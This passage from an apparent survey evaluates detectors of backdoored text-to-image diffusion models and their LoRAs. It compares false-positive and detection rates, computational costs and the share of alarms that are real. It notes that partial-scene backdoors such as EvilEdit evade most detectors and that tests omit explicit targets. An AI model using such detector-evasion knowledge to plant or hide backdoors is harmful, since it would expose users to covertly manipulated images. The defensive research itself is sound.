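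Liu and Zhang ran the fairest published test of detection thresholds set on clean prompts. For each of 15 attack settings, they set every detector's threshold using 1,000 clean prompts on the model being tested, then tested the detector on 500 clean and 500 triggered prompts. The table shows the averages and the detection rates for three difficult attacks.

| Detector | False positives, average | Detected, average | EvilEdit | IBA | SemBD |
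|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TokenScanner for prompts | 3.7% | 95.9% | 99.6% | 100% | 100% |
| NaviT2I | 10.3% | 68.1% | 32.2% | 37.8% | 27.6% |
| SET | 8.4% | 52.2% | 34.2% | 65.8% | 18.2% |
| GrainPS | 11.1% | 36.9% | 20.2% | 19.4% | 2.4% |
| DAA-S | 5.4% | 18.0% | 26.6% | 50.8% | 35.0% |
| DAA-I | 5.8% | 11.2% | 25.6% | 8.8% | 17.6% |

Thresholds set on clean prompts kept false alarms near the expected rate. NaviT2I flagged 10.3% of clean prompts, close to the 11.5% that its threshold implies. But these thresholds did not guarantee detection, and no detector except TokenScanner caught even 36% of EvilEdit or SemBD prompts.

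This test comes from the TokenScanner paper, and TokenScanner was the only method with access to a clean copy of each base model. Defenders who have that copy should use TokenScanner. Among the other methods, NaviT2I ranks first on average, but it raises about twice as many false alarms as DAA, and a stricter threshold would narrow its lead.

DAA-S had an AUROC of 85.0% on VillanDiffusion with a one-token trigger, but it detected only 2.2% of triggered prompts and wrongly flagged 4.8% of clean ones.

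A detector can have a high AUROC but miss every triggered prompt at a low false-alarm rate when triggered prompts all get similar scores. Suppose clean scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, low scores are suspicious, and every triggered prompt scores 15. Each triggered prompt then looks more suspicious than 85% of clean prompts, so the AUROC is 85%. But a threshold of 5, which flags 5% of clean prompts, catches no triggered prompts. To catch them, the defender would have to flag 15% of clean prompts as well.

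AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that nobody would use. The detection rate at a fixed, low false positive rate would be more useful to anyone choosing a detector.

### What detection costs

Denoising takes up most of the time. For a method that generates U images with V steps each, Wang and colleagues give the cost as proportional to

U × V × (time per step) + (time for the detector's own calculation)

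The measured times are roughly proportional to the number of steps. FTT takes 3.18 seconds for 50 steps, UFID takes 47.22 seconds for 750, and DAA-I takes 0.32 seconds for five, which is about 0.063 seconds per step in each case. At that speed, the 30 steps of SET or TNC-Detect would take about 1.9 seconds. NaviT2I's seven steps would take about half a second, including the extra time to record every layer.

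DAA-I would need about 9 hours to process 100,000 prompts on one RTX 4090, FTT about 88 hours and UFID about 55 days. Using four images instead of 15 would reduce UFID's time to about 15 days.

These totals overstate how much computation some methods add for a service that is going to generate the picture anyway. FTT, CDA, DAA, NDDL and TNC-Detect use signals from an ordinary run, so generation can continue from the same steps if the prompt passes. FTT's own calculation takes 0.09 milliseconds and DAA-S's takes 39. For SET, 25 of the 30 steps are extra work, as are nearly all of NaviT2I's steps and all of UFID's altered images.

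FTT does better than NaviT2I on this measure, although it takes longer in total. However, NaviT2I can reject a prompt before the service has run 50 steps to generate the image. Rejecting prompts early saves very little computation if triggered prompts are rare, but it matters to a service that shows users the image as it forms.

Checking a model once takes little time by comparison. Even TERD's 24 minutes is only about as long as generating 450 images at the speed above, though TERD was timed on a different graphics card and on much smaller models. TokenScanner checks a LoRA in a few seconds, so the human work that follows a false alarm is a greater burden than the scan.

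### How many alarms are real

Suppose a sharing site scans 10,000 LoRAs and 100 of them contain backdoors. With a detection rate of 96.55% and a false positive rate of 10.95%, TokenScanner would flag about 97 backdoored LoRAs and 1,084 clean ones. Only about 8% of the flagged LoRAs would be backdoored.

In general, if a share π of the LoRAs are backdoored, the detection rate is d and the false positive rate is f, the share of alarms that are real is

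dπ / (dπ + f(1 − π))

The table applies this to three versions of TokenScanner that Liu and Zhang tested. The default version uses four templates and a 90th-percentile threshold.

| Version | Detected | False positives | Flagged per 10,000 | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 96.55% | 10.95% | 1,181 | 8.2% |
| One template | 95.00% | 8.21% | 908 | 10.5% |
| 95th-percentile threshold | 84.29% | 5.24% | 603 | 14.0% |

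The strictest version halves the number of alarms but misses about 16 backdoors instead of three. These figures assume that 1% of LoRAs are backdoored. If the rate were one in 1,000, fewer than 1% of the default version's alarms would identify actual backdoors.

The scan is still useful as a first stage. Among the LoRAs that pass, only about one in 2,600 would be backdoored, compared with one in 100 before the scan. For each flagged LoRA, the site could generate four pictures from each of the five highest-scoring tokens. This would produce about 23,600 pictures in total and take about 21 hours on an RTX 4090. A person or another model would then have to judge them.

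The problem is worse for prompts because there are so many. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 prompts contain a trigger. At its average rates in Liu and Zhang's test, NaviT2I would catch 68 of them and raise about 10,300 false alarms. The prompt version of TokenScanner would catch 96 and raise about 3,600. For half of the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.1%.

A test with 500 clean prompts is too small to show that a detector's false alarm rate is as low as 0.1%. At that rate, 500 prompts would produce an average of 0.5 false alarms. Even if none occurred, the true rate could be as high as about 0.6%, at a 95% confidence level. Developers would need several thousand clean prompts, ideally written by real users.

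### Explicit and violent targets are missing from the tests

The tests use much milder targets than the pornography and violence usually mentioned in warnings about these backdoors. Wang and colleagues list 24 of DAA's 30 targets in words, including a white teapot, ducks in a river, a whale, a flamingo and the Eiffel Tower at night. None of these 24 is sexual, and the closest to violence is "The man with a rifle hunts in forest".

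The other side-by-side tests don't fill the gap. Zhai and colleagues' targets included a patch and a chow chow. The SET, NDDL and TokenScanner papers describe their triggers in more detail than their targets, and their main texts do not mention testing an explicit target. The zebras, sandwiches and astronauts used as targets in other papers are no closer to the threat.

Researchers have good reasons to avoid producing explicit or gory images, and a detector that reads attention maps may work equally well whether the target is harmless or obscene. How much of the picture the target replaces probably matters more. A backdoor that replaces the whole picture with an explicit image should resemble Rickrolling and VillanDiffusion, which most detectors catch. Detectors have the most trouble with backdoors that change only part of the scene, as EvilEdit and BadT2I do. Undressing a person the user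 asked for, or adding a wound, would be a change of this kind.

Explicit material could affect the detectors differently from teapots. If the training data contained few such images, the model's normal behavior on them may look unusual. This could help detection but also cause false alarms on legitimate prompts about war or medicine. BlackMirror has a more practical problem because some vision models refuse to describe sexual or violent images.

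For these targets, the defender knows something about what the attacker wants. An ordinary content filter that checks finished images for nudity or gore would work without information about the trigger, whether or not a backdoor caused the image. It would miss other harmful targets, such as propaganda or biased portrayals, and an attacker could train a backdoor to produce images that the filter misjudges. None of the five teams compared its detector with such a filter.
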